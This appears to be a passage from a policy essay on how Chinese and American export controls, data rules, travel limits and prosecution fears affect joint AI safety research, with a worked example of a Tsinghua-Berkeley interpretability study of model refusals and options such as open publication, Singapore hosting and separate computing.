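Human genetic data is much harder to use in joint research. In China, foreign organisations need a Chinese partner to study it and usually need approval for an international project. Sending the genomes of more than 500 people abroad can trigger a security review. Since April 2025, the United States has banned many commercial deals that would give Chinese parties access to genomic data on more than 100 Americans. A joint study of how a chatbot refuses biology questions can avoid both sets of rules by using no human data.

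Travelling between the two countries may be harder than sending data. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities worried that travellers might reveal confidential information or that the American government might detain them. The Information reported the next month that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Professors seem to have more freedom to travel, since Yao and others attended IDAIS in London in 2026, but they don't know how unreleased models work.

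China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data "related to national security and interests". An American evaluator who asks engineers in Hangzhou about an unreleased model's hacking ability might worry that the law covers her notes.

### One study under both sets of rules

Research groups at Tsinghua and Berkeley might want to find out together what makes a model refuse a dangerous request. They would look for patterns in the model's internal activity, change those patterns and see whether its behaviour changes. They could do this interpretability research on two very different models.

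They might start with a small open Chinese model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6.3 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/160 of the Chinese limit. It is also far too small to meet the other two tests, and its weights are already public.

Or they might want to know when the refusals first appeared during training. For that they need checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves as training goes on. Suppose a Chinese company lends checkpoints of a closed model with 2.5 trillion parameters to Tsinghua and lets Berkeley use them.

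| Step | Small open model | Unpublished checkpoints of the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley gets the weights | Nobody needs a licence | The company should register now and would probably need a licence later |
| Berkeley sends its code to Tsinghua | No licence if the code is public or the team means to publish it | The same, unless the team has accepted limits on publication |
| The groups discuss early results | No licence if they mean to publish | Perhaps an American licence if the results are secret and the company is on the Entity List |
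| They publish | No licence | The company has to agree, and may need a Chinese licence for technical details about the model |

The small project faces about as few restrictions as any international research. Berkeley can download the model, Tsinghua can download Berkeley's code, and the two teams can discuss the results every week. They still have to check for grant conditions, talent-programme contracts and possible military links. A Tsinghua student may not get a visa, but she can join by video.

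Chinese law is the first obstacle for the large project. An agreement that lets Berkeley use the checkpoints appears to count as licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, which requires registration. Once the catalogue takes effect, the company would apply for a licence. It might get one automatically if officials accept that the project is joint research using overseas resources, but they would have to refuse if the model had been trained on core data.

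Publishing the final model may not solve this. The finished weights would then be in the public domain, but the earlier checkpoints and training records would not. Berkeley could study how the finished model refuses requests but might still need permission to study how it learned to refuse them.

American law would not normally stop Berkeley from receiving the checkpoints, because the Entity List restricts exports to an organisation, not from it. The law could restrict what Berkeley sends back, however, because its findings could lose the fundamental-research exemption if the company demanded secrecy. Berkeley could probably still share most of them with Tsinghua, but it would need a licence to send them to a developer on the Entity List, such as Zhipu. A contract that let the company remove its own trade secrets, but not suppress the findings, would avoid much of this problem.

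If the unpublished checkpoints came from Anthropic instead, Berkeley would be the side that needed permission to share them. Commerce currently has no general rule on closed weights, but the June controls suggest it would object to sending Anthropic's checkpoints. Anthropic would almost certainly refuse long before officials considered the question.

The Chinese draft and American law can both make it easier to publish work than to share it privately. Under the Chinese draft, a company could get an automatic licence to release its checkpoints to the public, yet might have to wait for permission to share them with one laboratory in California. In the United States, publishing a finding frees it from the export rules, while passing it on privately may not. This works well for interpretability research on small models, but badly for a dangerous jailbreak or a weakness in a biological filter,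 which researchers should share only with a few people who can fix it.

### Unclear rules and formal bans

Formal bans would stop few of the safest joint projects between rivals. A protocol for reporting incidents, a verification exercise on a small model and a shared test of agent hijacking can all use public or harmless material. Unclear rules probably harm these projects more than bans do, because scientists may abandon legal work if nobody can confirm that it is legal.

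The Chinese ministry has told companies to judge for themselves whether the registration duty covers a technology, though they can ask officials for help. Two lawyers who took part in consultations on the draft told Yuyuantantian that companies now mainly want clearer operating guidance. Accounts differ on which models the draft would ban from export. A researcher told Global Times that "core large models" would be prohibited, whereas Yuyuantantian describes a ban on models trained on core data. An engineer who read only the first account might think China was about to ban the export of its best models.

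Some Chinese researchers openly criticise the government's management of the catalogue, calling it "weak" in an analysis by the consultancy Trivium that Personal Learnings reposted. The analysis describes the system as opaque, slow and more reactive than strategic. The researchers propose clearer tests modelled on American export controls. The October draft may be a step in that direction, since it contains more numbers than a vague rule would.

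American scientists have a different fear, of being prosecuted over links to China. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, with hiding such links. It dropped the case a year later. Chen was not guilty of anything, but his colleagues had seen him spend that year defending himself.

A survey of about 1,300 professors of Chinese descent at American universities, published by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2023, found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 65% worried about collaborating with China. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, and the Justice Department had ended its programme of China cases before the survey was published. Even so, the figures suggest that fear, and not only formal bans, discourages collaboration, especially among many of the people best able to run bilingual projects.

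The effect of these limits is easy to exaggerate. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton worked with Chinese universities on SafeProtein, a study of safeguards in protein models. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. Some scientists will also cite the law to avoid projects that don't interest them. Nobody has counted how many joint safety studies the rules have stopped, so the claim that vague rules do more harm than bans is a judgement, though a fairly safe one for projects on open models.

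Governments could reduce the uncertainty with little effort. The US Commerce Department and China's Commerce Ministry could each publish a short list of safety work that needs no licence, such as interpretability research on models with public weights, tests made from harmless questions, and standard forms for reporting incidents. Each could do this without trusting the other. A Berkeley administrator with such a list could approve a project in an afternoon.

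### Open publication

Partners can avoid most legal trouble by publishing everything they use and find. They would choose a model whose weights are already public, put the code online before exchanging it, refuse any secrecy clause and tell their universities about all funding. This approach suits research on refusals, honesty and repeatability, but it suits only the harmless part of research on hacking or biology.

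### Third-country hosts

Singapore is the obvious place to meet. It has hosted both rounds of the Singapore Consensus, and Chinese scientists would not need American visas to attend a workshop there, nor would Americans have to travel to China. NeurIPS likewise added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because of visa problems.

Working in a third country helps with travel much more than with export law. Sending checkpoints from Beijing to Singapore is still an export from China, and American controls can still apply to American technology when someone sends it on to another country. Chinese officials are also alert to companies that move technology through Singapore. Rong's article repeats a complaint from a Fudan University institute that Manus had "washed" itself by moving there before its sale to Meta.

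Chinese and American rules also conflict over computing power. China would automatically license a company to put a restricted model on its own cloud abroad. But the United States generally refuses to export AI chips to Chinese-owned data centres outside China, according to CFR, a New York think tank. The arrangement Beijing would find easiest is therefore one of the hardest to supply with American chips.

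A university in Singapore that owned its machines would be a better host. It should still check the licence conditions on its chips, because some American licences require applicants to identify end users in China and to show that no prohibited party will get remote access, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). If a Chinese developer took part, the November 2026 rule on supplying large amounts of computing to companies based in China could also matter, although a study of a 7-billion-parameter model would need far less computing than that rule seems to target.

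### Separate computing

The partners could also leave the sensitive model where it is and move the experiment to it. For the large Chinese model, the study could go like this:

1. The two groups write the analysis code together, test it on a small open model and publish it.
2. The Chinese company runs the code on its own machines. Berkeley never receives the checkpoints or logs in to the machines.
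3. The company also runs the code on the open model, so that Berkeley can repeat that part and compare the results.
4. A lawyer checks the output before it leaves China, and the company sends only summary figures.

The partners can agree on a size limit for the output. If the company stores each of the model's 2.5 trillion parameters in one byte, a checkpoint takes up 2.5 terabytes. That is about 60 million times the size of a table of 10,000 results at four bytes each, which takes up 40 kilobytes. Nobody could rebuild the model from that table, though someone might still learn something about how the company trained it from a few well-chosen numbers.

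Under the ministry's test, this arrangement probably doesn't count as restricted technology leaving China, but the company should ask the ministry, because officials have not ruled on this kind of study. The arrangement also fits American law fairly well, since the code is public and Berkeley sends nothing secret. An American developer could run the same code on its own unreleased model and send back a table of the same size.

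Berkeley would have to trust the company about the checkpoints. Step 3 shows that the company can run the code properly, but the company could still change the numbers for its own model. The two sides could ask a trusted engineer in the company's country to watch the run, or have the company publish hashes of its checkpoints and raw results so that an inspector could compare them later.

Separate computing also removes some of the benefit. Berkeley's students could not explore the checkpoints themselves and immediately follow up on anything strange, because each new idea would need another run and another legal check. This is tolerable for a study with a clear question, but interpretability researchers often work out what to look for only as they explore.
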